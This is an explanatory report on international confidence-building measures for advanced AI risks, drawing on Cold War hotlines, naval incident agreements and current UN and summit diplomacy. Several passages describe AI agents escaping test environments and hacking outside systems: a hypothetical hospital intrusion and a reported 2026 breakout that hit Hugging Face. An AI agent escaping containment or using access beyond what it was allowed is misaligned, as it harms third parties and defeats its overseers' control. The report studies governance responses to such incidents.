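# International confidence-building measures on advanced AI risks

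## What confidence-building measures are and how they differ from domestic regulation

Confidence-building measures are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to make their conduct more predictable to one another and lower the risk of conflict through misunderstanding. Examples include a telephone line between two defence ministries and a few weeks' notice of an army exercise near a border. The term entered diplomatic language at the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security, as Puscas notes in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Governments have since applied the idea to cyberspace and outer space. Researchers and officials now propose such measures for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. Agents are AI systems that plan and act with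 little human direction, using tools such as a browser or a command line.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which keeps a public repository of military confidence-building measures, calls such measures voluntary by definition, so a government commits only to what it wants to. A state can adopt a measure alone, or two states or a whole region can agree on one. The parties need not have equal forces or agree on how dangerous their situation is. But they must all want to avoid escalation, and each government must expect the measure's benefits to outweigh its political drawbacks. The office also warns that the number of measures a state joins does not correlate with how secure it is.

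Puscas lists how confidence-building measures can fail. A government can carry out only the parts that suit it, use the measure to deceive, or change course when its domestic politics change. Even a measure that works does not resolve the underlying dispute. But it need not slow anyone's AI programme, which makes it easier for governments to accept.

### Why states misread one another

Governments have to infer other governments' capabilities and intentions from incomplete evidence. A state that puts AI into its air defences to protect its cities also weakens its neighbour's ability to retaliate, and the neighbour cannot tell which was the aim. If the neighbour responds by building more missiles, the first state cannot tell whether they are meant for retaliation or a first strike.

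AI adds to this in several ways. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop, distinguishes three, following the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. An accident happens when an AI system malfunctions. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators use a system inappropriately and make a tense situation worse. Unintentional conflict can follow when nobody is sure how an algorithm will behave, because that uncertainty makes it harder for a state to signal its intentions to an adversary.

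The consequences of a malfunction depend partly on the political situation. Puscas gives the example of a drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace when tensions are high, which may have far graver consequences than an ordinary planning error. She adds that skirmishes in disputed territory rarely grow into wars, partly because each side expects the other's commanders to use some discretion and look for ways to avoid escalation. An automated response may not allow for that discretion.

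An older case shows how hard it is to tell who decided what. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. Shoker and colleagues report that Aegis first classified the airliner as a military aircraft and later as a civilian one, but the crew kept relying on the first classification. The commander of a nearby ship had judged the plane to be civilian, but he trusted the Aegis identification over his own judgement and said nothing. Outsiders could see that an American warship had destroyed an airliner, but they could not see this sequence of events, and without it an error is hard to tell from a deliberate order.

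AI agents could also cause incidents outside the armed forces that one government mistakes for an attack by another. Suppose an agent being tested by a company in one country escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital network in another. The hospital's analysts find an intrusion from foreign addresses, but the logs alone may not show whether an intelligence service ordered it, a criminal rented the model, or no one ordered it. Cyber incidents are already easy to misread because investigators struggle to attribute them and attackers can plant false clues, as interface's *Cyber Confidence Building Measures* points out. A prompt, credible message from the first country's government could settle the question before the second country retaliates.

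One fair objection is that the second government might not believe the message. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar who briefed the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisers, called this the central paradox of the field, because states need these measures most when trust is lowest, which is also when they are least willing to cooperate. The United Nations' report on that briefing, *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), offers a partial answer by distinguishing measures that build trust, which often take years of political investment, from measures that build confidence, which can work between parties that distrust each other. A hotline, for example, can be useful to two governments that dislike each other if both want to avoid fighting by mistake.

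### Types of measure

The repository in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Military confidence building measures* has five headings: communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraint, training and education, and cooperation and integration. Shoker and colleagues reduced that list to four by dropping constraint and training as separate headings and adding transparency. Many measures fit under more than one heading.

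Communication and coordination measures include hotlines, named contacts and advance notice of military activity. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes an AI version, a standing forum in which the U.S. and Chinese governments would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of AI incidents, and review incidents afterwards.

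Under observation and verification measures, states invite each other's officers to watch exercises or demonstrations of new weapons. The closest AI counterpart would be an invitation to watch an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The workshop's own example was content provenance, a record attached to an image or video that shows which model made it and who edited it later. A government that received an alarming video in a crisis could check this record. Watermarking, a related but weaker method, had a serious flaw in 2023 because ordinary image compression could remove some watermarks.

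Cooperation and integration measures are joint activities. For AI, the workshop proposed collaborative red teaming, in which people from several organizations probe the same model for dangerous abilities or failures. It pointed to Locked Shields, an annual cyber-defence exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre. More than two thousand experts from 32 countries took part in the exercise in 2022.

System cards are an example of transparency in AI. In a system card, a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming. The developer can publish one without giving outsiders access to the model, which is convenient for the developer but leaves a foreign reader with no independent way to check the card. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an adversary may have reasons to overstate or understate what its models can do. They would therefore pair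 system cards with joint red teaming.

The workshop's list omits the UN repository's "constraint" heading, which covers limits on troop movements, weapons and exercises. Puscas mentions a comparable measure for AI, restricting its use in nuclear operations. The omission matters because every item on the workshop's list concerns what the parties tell each other, label or practise together, so a state could adopt them all without giving up any system.

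### The 2023 workshop

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California hosted the workshop and published its proceedings in August 2023. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The 23 named authors, who wrote in a personal capacity, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Berkeley and several think tanks; other participants stayed anonymous. None of the named affiliations is a government body or a Chinese institution. The list of measures therefore reflects what a group of mostly American specialists thought useful, and it is weak evidence of what the Chinese or US government would sign.

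The introduction to the proceedings lists seven measures:

- hotlines for use in a crisis
- exchange of reports on incidents
- published documents that describe a model or system, such as system cards
- provenance records and watermarks for AI-generated content
- joint red teaming exercises
- table-top exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imagined crisis
- exchange of datasets and evaluations

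(The abstract counts six, because it merges the two kinds of exercise.)

One reason to use voluntary measures rather than a treaty is that developers often learn what a model can do only after training, when red teaming and evaluations reveal new abilities. A treaty that took years to negotiate might therefore describe the wrong systems. Existing forums also leave gaps. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons deals with weapons, and a model that produces a convincing fake of a president's surrender speech does not obviously count as one.

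Confidence-building measures also have diplomatic advantages. A few governments can agree on a small measure with less time and money than a large conference needs. A government that would not stake its full credibility on a treaty may still try something it can modify or abandon, and the parties can start small and build towards formal rules. But the ease of abandoning these measures is also their weak point. In February 2023, the People's Liberation Army refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, an episode the proceedings discuss.

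Shoker and colleagues also argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so rivals can share the former and keep the latter to themselves. This argument holds better for some measures than for others. A dataset of requests that a model ought to refuse probably reveals little about how to build a stronger model. But the results of testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon are information about its capabilities. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that US export controls cover some dual-use information of this sort, and that many companies avoid the problem by testing only with uncontrolled material.

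They also left cyber risks out of scope because they thought the law and norms of cyber conflict deserved a separate forum. That choice looks worse now that an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, treats AI-enabled cyber risks and biological misuse as the logical starting points for talks between China and the United States.

Official opinion on the choice between treaties and voluntary steps has moved toward the workshop's view. The UN advisory board expects measures for emerging technologies to stay incremental and non-binding in the near term, and wants them to complement existing frameworks. For military AI, it suggests information sharing, common standards for testing and evaluation, structured dialogues, and help for states with less technical capacity. These findings are interim, and the full recommendations are due in June 2027.

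### The contrast with domestic AI regulation

Shoker and colleagues write that domestic and regional AI rules govern the relationship between companies and consumers, while confidence-building measures address risks that arise between states. This distinction is a useful start, but it defines domestic regulation too narrowly. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss-of-control events and the theft of model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. Neither is an ordinary consumer complaint, so domestic AI regulation here means rules that a state or the European Union imposes on companies under its jurisdiction and enforces through regulators and courts, whether the rules protect customers or the public at large.

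| | Confidence-building measure | Domestic AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Governments, sometimes with companies that volunteer | Companies under the state's jurisdiction |
| Whom it protects | The participating states and their populations, from conflict through misunderstanding | Consumers and the public |
| Source of the duty | A political promise, or a state's own unilateral decision | Statute, regulation or licence |
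| Evidence available | What the other side discloses or lets others observe, plus a state's own intelligence | Records, reports and inspections that the law can compel |
| What follows a breach | Protest, loss of credibility, an end to reciprocal steps | Orders, fines, lawsuits |

The same document can serve as both a confidence-building measure and a part of domestic regulation. A system card, for example, may satisfy a regulator and also inform another country's foreign ministry. According to the workshop's conclusion, developers and governments were already working on some of its measures as consumer protections. Confidence-building measures and domestic regulation differ in who can demand the document and what happens if it proves false.

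The hospital example shows the limits of both domestic regulation and confidence-building measures. A reporting law may require the company to tell its own regulator that an agent escaped, but it does not by itself entitle the government of the hospital's country to be told. Under a confidence-building measure, the company's government could promise to pass the warning on. However, that government can pass on only what it knows, and it may know nothing unless the company has told someone.

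### Who can deliver what

This dependence on companies is the main respect in which AI differs from the military cases. Troops and missiles belong to governments. Private companies build most advanced AI models, and the UN advisory board wants better ways to build trust between states and private actors and to bring companies' technical knowledge into the design of such measures. A workable measure usually needs several of the following participants:

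- Foreign ministries can open talks, agree on a text and make a political promise on behalf of the government.
- Defence ministries can run military hotlines and explain how their own forces use AI.
- AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks (their official names vary), can compare methods with foreign counterparts and run the same evaluations.
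- Regulators can compel companies to report, and can share what the law allows them to share.
- Developers can supply the models, the logs and usually the earliest knowledge that something has gone wrong.
- International bodies can offer a meeting place, common terms and a directory of contacts. The UN held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports, and UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) describes UN proposals on cyber security for points of contact and exchanges between national emergency response teams.
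- Unofficial experts can try out ideas that officials cannot yet endorse. American and Chinese specialists have quietly discussed loss of control, AI-enabled cyber threats, biological risks and terminology, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

Analysts of US–China relations tend to divide the work between technical and political bodies. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts in government agencies, who would exchange information and research without bargaining over concessions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* would assign evaluation to expert bodies and political oversight to diplomatic and national-security institutions. It adds that each side needs an institution that can assess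 the same capabilities, use the same terms and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. A testing institute that cannot commit its government needs the backing of a ministry, which in turn relies on the institute to interpret the test results.

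## What earlier confidence-building measures achieved

Governments have used versions of most of these measures for decades, covering warships, armies, laboratories and computer networks. Some kept working even when relations between the parties were at their worst, while others failed as soon as one government decided it had more to gain by staying silent.

### The Washington–Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to transmit and translate, so each leader risked responding to a situation that had already changed. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between their leaders. It carried typed text instead of speech, which left time for translation. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount the crisis and the agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the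 Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They write that both governments accepted that war might come but wanted any war to follow from a deliberate decision, not from an accident or a misunderstanding.

Leaders first relied on the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that US carrier aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. Soviet officers tracking those aircraft could otherwise have concluded that the United States was entering the war. Two days later Premier Alexei Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, a claim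 Carter did not believe.

A hotline can carry threats and false statements as easily as explanations, and no one can show that the Washington–Moscow hotline prevented a war. The best evidence of its value is the Liberty message, in which Johnson explained an ambiguous movement of aircraft while it was happening. The Soviet fleet could see the aircraft and compare his explanation with what they did next.

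### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews buzzed, shadowed and sometimes bumped each other on the high seas. The US government proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet government accepted in November 1970, and representatives of the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972. According to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea*, Soviet leaders apparently feared that their young, inexperienced officers might rashly start a superpower confrontation.

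The rules are specific enough for a ship's captain to follow. Ships must stay clear of each other's formations and keep a safe distance when spying. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics above them. The Federation of American Scientists also lists three procedures: each side normally gives three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, passes information about incidents through naval attachés in the two capitals, and attends an annual review. During the first year, the navies added signals that let commanding officers tell each other their intentions. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. Neither navy gave up any ships or weapons, and the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines, as the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea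 Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes.

The annual review of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement nearly lapsed in 1980. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes the argument in Washington over whether to postpone the meeting due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review existed to deal with violations. The delegation went but refused the usual lavish hospitality, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

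Both sides made complaints. In 1983 US Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The US Navy had also changed how its pilots approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected.

Incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement's signature, according to Pedrozo (2012) in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. This is the clearest figure available, but it is weak because Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, takes it from a retired admiral's article and does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Forty incidents a year is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct.

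Other things changed around 1972 as well. Winkler traced the earlier incidents to the growth of the Soviet navy, the war in Vietnam and the resulting closeness of the two fleets, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. By 1972 American forces were leaving Vietnam, and Richard Nixon and Brezhnev were trying to improve relations generally. Calmer relations could have produced both the agreement and the fall in incidents. (The Soviet navy kept growing, however, which should have pushed the number up.)

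Episodes from tense periods are better evidence, because calmer relations cannot explain them. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident, and Pedrozo partly credits the agreement. Ten years later, at one of the worst moments of the decade for relations, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships began to interfere with the American and Japanese search for wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreed procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began With a Lie* (2016) that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out," and they did.

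Nearly all of this testimony is American. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American participant but used virtually no Russian sources. It remains unclear whether Soviet officers thought the agreement restrained them, or whether they had their own reasons to stop.

The agreement worked less well where the parties disagreed about the law. It covered only the high seas, and in early 1988 Soviet ships rammed two US warships that were asserting a right of passage through waters just off Crimea. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called such operations provocative. The American representative, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. The two governments settled the matter the following year, when Moscow acknowledged the right of passage and Washington accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate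 that right so provocatively.

The agreement outlived the Soviet Union, but it did not stop deliberate intimidation. In April 2016 Russian attack aircraft passed within an estimated 30 feet of the USS Donald Cook in the Baltic. Two months later the United States and Russia reaffirmed the agreement in Naples, as Stars and Stripes reported in *Navy chief* (2016). The two navies held their annual meeting in Moscow as late as May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

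### The same idea between the United States and China

The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it borrowed many provisions from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, including annual meetings with confidential discussions, but left out the signalling system. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Officials discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement five months later, at a special meeting in Guam. Horowitz and Scharre concede that incidents have continued despite this agreement and a 2014 memorandum.

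Pedrozo offers two explanations that matter for AI. First, the American and Soviet navies both wanted freedom to operate across the world's oceans, whereas China and the United States disagree about whether military surveillance is lawful in the waters where they meet. Second, the 1972 agreement bound navies, but most of the Chinese harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies. When Chinese vessels obstructed the USNS Impeccable in March 2009, the two that tried to snag its towed cable were commercial cargo ships directed by government vessels. Pedrozo was arguing against a new agreement with China, and his low opinion of the Chinese navy is out of date, but his point about who does the harassing still holds.

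### Army exercises in Europe

Puscas recounts that the first European measures, agreed by 35 states at Helsinki in 1975, covered information exchange, notification and observation of military activities. They set a high threshold for notification and gave no right to inspect. The Stockholm Document of 1986 went much further, requiring states to give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks and to invite observers once the number of troops reached 17,000. Each state also had to accept up to three inspections a year on its territory. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

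The Soviet Union had resisted inspections of this kind for decades before accepting them under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West for many other reasons. The inspections probably reassured NATO governments that his policy was real, but they did not create it.

The Vienna Document of 1990 added an annual exchange of data on forces, and later editions lowered the notification threshold to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. But the document did not require 42 days' notice of exercises called without warning to the troops involved, and Russia came to rely on such exercises. It held a very large one in February 2014, as its forces were seizing Crimea. States last updated the document in 2011. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the procedure for unusual military activity and asked Russia to explain the forces massing near its border. The Ukrainian foreign minister said that Russia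 had not answered within the 48 hours allowed, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

A notification rule helps a government that means no harm to prove it, but a government preparing an attack can use an exemption or ignore requests for an explanation. Ukraine's request still had some value because a refusal to explain is evidence, though satellite images had already shown most of what Ukraine was asking about.

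### Declarations on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 1986 its parties therefore agreed to exchange annual declarations to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". By 15 April each year, they now report on high-containment and other research laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks, past weapons programmes, relevant laws and vaccine factories. The exchange has very little administrative support, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...* (2025) describes. The parties fund the unit, and in 2022 they agreed to raise its staff from three to four.

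Participation has grown slowly. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on the treaty talks, states that 106 declarations were submitted in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2024 total, then a record, represented about 60 per cent of the parties. By 12 September 2025, 108 of 189 parties had submitted that year's declaration. Almost forty years after the exchange began, a large minority still does not submit a declaration in any given year, although parties had agreed that they "are to implement" the exchange.

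Even if more states submitted declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), this would not show that more of them comply with it. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues note that the declarations may be incomplete or inaccurate, that they receive too little analysis, and that access to many of them is restricted. The Soviet Union took part in the early exchanges while running a vast secret biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations lack the detail needed to judge compliance. Asking for more detail might reduce the number of states that reply, while simplifying the form might increase it but make the replies less useful.

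The exchange has a less visible benefit inside governments. To fill in the form, an official has to find out which laboratories the state runs or regulates, and ministries that rarely discuss biology with each other have to share information.

### Cyber measures

European states, the United States and Canada adopted cyber measures through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 2013 and 2016. Each government names contact points whom others can reach about a cyber incident, and officials test from time to time whether the contacts respond. These tests can show that the directory works, but not that it has calmed a crisis. Russia and Ukraine both belonged to the OSCE when hackers whom Western governments linked to Russian intelligence cut power to parts of Ukraine in 2015. Horowitz and Scharre blame the slow growth of cyber norms on disagreement over basic definitions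 and on governments' desire to keep their freedom of action.

In the best-known bilateral promise, made in September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover espionage for national security. The following June, the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China. Supporters of the deal took this as a success.

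But FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. That May, US prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption inside them. The promise may have confirmed a change already under way. The theft may also have continued in less visible forms, as more careful hackers took over from the military units that investigators had learned to recognize. US trade officials concluded in 2018 that Chinese cyber theft of commercial secrets had continued. A security company sees only the networks it monitors, so its figures cannot show whether China stole less or hid the theft better.

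### The unanswered call of February 2023

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese side declined, although the equipment worked and both sides knew whom to call.

China's defence ministry explained that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation because it had used force against a civilian airship. Some analysts largely accept this explanation and say that Beijing treats military contact as part of the political relationship, to be withheld when the relationship is bad. Others point to the Communist Party's control of the armed forces. A Chinese minister or general may have no authority to discuss a crisis until the party leadership has settled its position, and an early call would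 only expose that lack of authority. A third view is that Chinese strategists distrust hotlines because an American commander who expects to resolve a collision by phone may take more risks near China's coast.

These explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is authority, the Americans might do better with a contact closer to the party leadership, or with a message that needs no immediate reply. If Beijing withholds contact as a protest, or thinks the line makes American operations safer at China's expense, a better-placed contact will not help. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and they may all be partly true. But it is a reason not to judge any crisis line, including the new US–China channel for AI incidents, merely by its existence.

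### What lasting measures have in common

Governments tend to agree on these measures when they already want to avoid a clash, so a measure may last partly because of that wish. Designers can still learn from how the 1972 agreement survived years in which many other contacts stopped.

Naval officers ran the Incidents at Sea Agreement. McKinney reports that Winkler thought its durability depended on two provisions, communication through naval attachés instead of diplomats and an annual review. The fixed date for the review mattered in 1980, because the Americans would have had to cancel a meeting to show their anger, and Cifrino could identify what they would lose by cancelling. The Washington–Moscow hotline carries only test messages between crises, but it requires very little of either party, which may be why it has lasted too.

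Both navies also benefited, because a collision endangered Soviet pilots and sailors as much as American ones, and each side could raise its own complaints at the review. By contrast, a state that submits a careful biological declaration gets little in return from a neighbour that submits none.

The rules covered conduct that the other side could see, such as an aircraft simulating an attack on a ship. By contrast, a foreign official reading a declaration of laboratories cannot tell whether one has been left out. The parties also kept the subject narrow and excluded activities they would not give up, such as submarine operations.

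A narrow rule can still limit harm when confidence-building measures fail to prevent fighting. India and China had agreed on a series of measures for their disputed border, but these did not prevent deadly fighting there in 2020. Both sides largely avoided firearms, however, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down.

### The proposal for an autonomous incidents agreement

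Horowitz and Scharre took the naval agreement as a model for military AI. A machine lacks the discretion a human officer can use to avoid escalation. If an autonomous drone fires on a foreign patrol, the other government cannot tell whether a leader ordered the shot, and the drone's own government may not be sure why the drone fired.

Horowitz and Scharre present an "international autonomous incidents agreement" as an idea for discussion, not a finished recommendation. It would set rules for how autonomous systems operate, especially at sea and in the air. States could tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, consult through their armed forces and perhaps open a hotline for incidents. The agreement need not be legally binding, but its rules would have to be in writing.

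Under the proposal, states would check a system's behaviour rather than its code. No state will let a rival inspect its warships' software, but the rival can watch what a drone does and compare it with the rules. The best rules would also be self-enforcing, so that a party that breaks them hurts itself. For example, a state could promise that its autonomous ships will fire only if fired on first. If every state programmed its ships that way and the others believed it, no state would have a reason to have its ships shoot first. A state could even declare the rule unilaterally, much as a driver might announce which side of the road she will use.

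Horowitz and Scharre also describe how such rules fail. For centuries European states followed prize law, which governed how ships at war could stop, search and seize other vessels. Submarines could not comply without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so commanders abandoned the rules in the First World War. A state that gained a large advantage from letting its drones shoot first would likewise be tempted to abandon rules against it.

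The comparison with ships holds reasonably well for drones. Ship captains have long acted under standing orders with little supervision, and governments found ways to make their conduct predictable. Armed forces own their drones and can change how they operate them, as both navies did with their ships after their annual reviews. Foreign crews can see a drone, photograph it and usually identify its owner.

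AI agents that work in computer networks fit the model much less well, and Horowitz and Scharre did not design it for them. Private companies develop and run most of these agents. A foreign ministry would need a law or a contract to make a company's engineers keep their distance the way a navy can order its captains to. The cargo ships that obstructed the Impeccable exposed a similar gap, because they were not part of the armed forces that the agreement covered.

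Unlike ships, AI agents can also be copied. A developer can run thousands of copies of one agent at once, and anyone who obtains the weights can run more in another country, under different instructions. When the Soviet navy agreed to stop a practice, it could stop it throughout the fleet, but a government that promises to correct an agent's behaviour can at most guarantee this for the copies within its reach. Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and a developer could attach a digital identifier to its agents for a similar purpose. But they warn that markings work only if states have strong reasons to be truthful, and someone who has copied an agent to attack a hospital has a strong reason to remove the identifier or forge another company's.

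The hardest problem is attribution. The American and Soviet officers who met each year could argue about whose captain had turned too late because both sides knew which ships had been there. In the hospital network case, investigators may not know that an AI agent was involved, so the monitoring that makes Horowitz and Scharre's rules enforceable at sea would be impossible. Much of the missing evidence would be in the developer's logs, so an annual review of AI incidents could work as the naval one did only if companies handed over those logs before the officials met.

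## Choosing partners and a forum

A government that wants to set up a confidence-building measure on advanced AI can approach its main rival, a small group of states that share its outlook, or all states. The choice is less obvious than it was for the American and Soviet navies in 1972, which negotiated with each other because their ships kept meeting. Most of the leading AI developers work in two countries, but an agent that escapes a test in California can end up in a network anywhere.

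### Two rivals, a small group or all states

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the relevant hardware. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, as summarized by Brookings. Two governments can also agree on a text quickly, and each can admit a failure to the other in private. But the measure then depends on a single relationship and can fail when that relationship sours, as when Austin's call went unanswered in 2023. Other states would also have no right to the warnings that the two exchange.

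Friendly governments can show each other things they would hide from a rival, such as how much a model can help someone make a biological weapon. However, they are already unlikely to go to war over a misread incident, so an agreement among them does little directly to solve the problem that confidence-building measures address. It can still produce definitions and methods that they can later offer to a rival.

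Clubs can also deepen the division between rivals. Several participants in a Brookings discussion in July 2026 worried that two organizations could do this. One is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals, with 24 signatories. The other is the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, have signed its founding agreement.

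A forum of all states has the best claim to speak for those who bear the risks, but it is slow. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible", a remark quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

Diplomats from every UN regional group discussed the choice of forum at a closed UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, which Puscas summarizes. Some warned that malicious actors would move to countries without constraints, and that small groups would develop local ideas of risk that would be "impossible" to turn into common ones later. Others pointed out that regional measures had worked well for cyber security. The cyber record suggests that the warnings were too pessimistic. The OSCE began naming contact points in 2013, and this did not stop the UN from opening a global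 directory of cyber contacts in 2024.

| | Two rivals | Like-minded group | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast if both leaders want a deal | Usually fast | Slow |
| Candour | Possible in private, limited by mistrust | Highest | Low, because delegates speak for the record |
| Legitimacy | Weak outside the two capitals | Weak among states left out | Highest |
| Coverage of advanced developers | High for the United States and China | Depends on whether either of them joins | Complete on paper, but the United States resists commitments |

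### The AI summits, 2023–2026

The best-known forum for advanced AI is a series of summits with no permanent members or secretariat. Each host chooses the guests and the theme. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there on the risks of the most capable models. The meeting also launched work on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of those risks.

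At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would identify and handle severe risks. The Paris summit in February 2025 focused more on investment and public benefit. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration in February 2026. The United States rejoined China in endorsing it, but the text contained voluntary initiatives and no firm commitments. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

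The summit declarations gained signatories as their subject moved away from catastrophic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of progress. The summits' more lasting results came from work that some participants did alongside the declarations. For example, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley meeting, and several governments agreed at Seoul to link such institutes in a network. A summit therefore suits a government that already has partners and needs a deadline or an audience. It is a poor forum for a measure that someone must run between summits, because the next host may have other interests.

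### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) cites a UN report that found 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies open to all regions, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

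The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release carried by EIN Presswire. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. They kept policy recommendations out of its first report, published in July 2026, because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence.

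A second, more practical report in September dealt with AI agents. It drew on an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *More than 20 Countries Issue Joint Statement*, in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the panel proposed limiting agents' tools, recording what they do and keeping a means of shutting them down. A foreign ministry could use such a report to get an account of an incident from a source other than Washington or Beijing. But the panel cannot compel companies to hand over logs, so it depends on what they and outside investigators disclose.

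The Global Dialogue is a meeting of governments, joined by companies, researchers and civil society. Its first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, issued a summary of the discussion.

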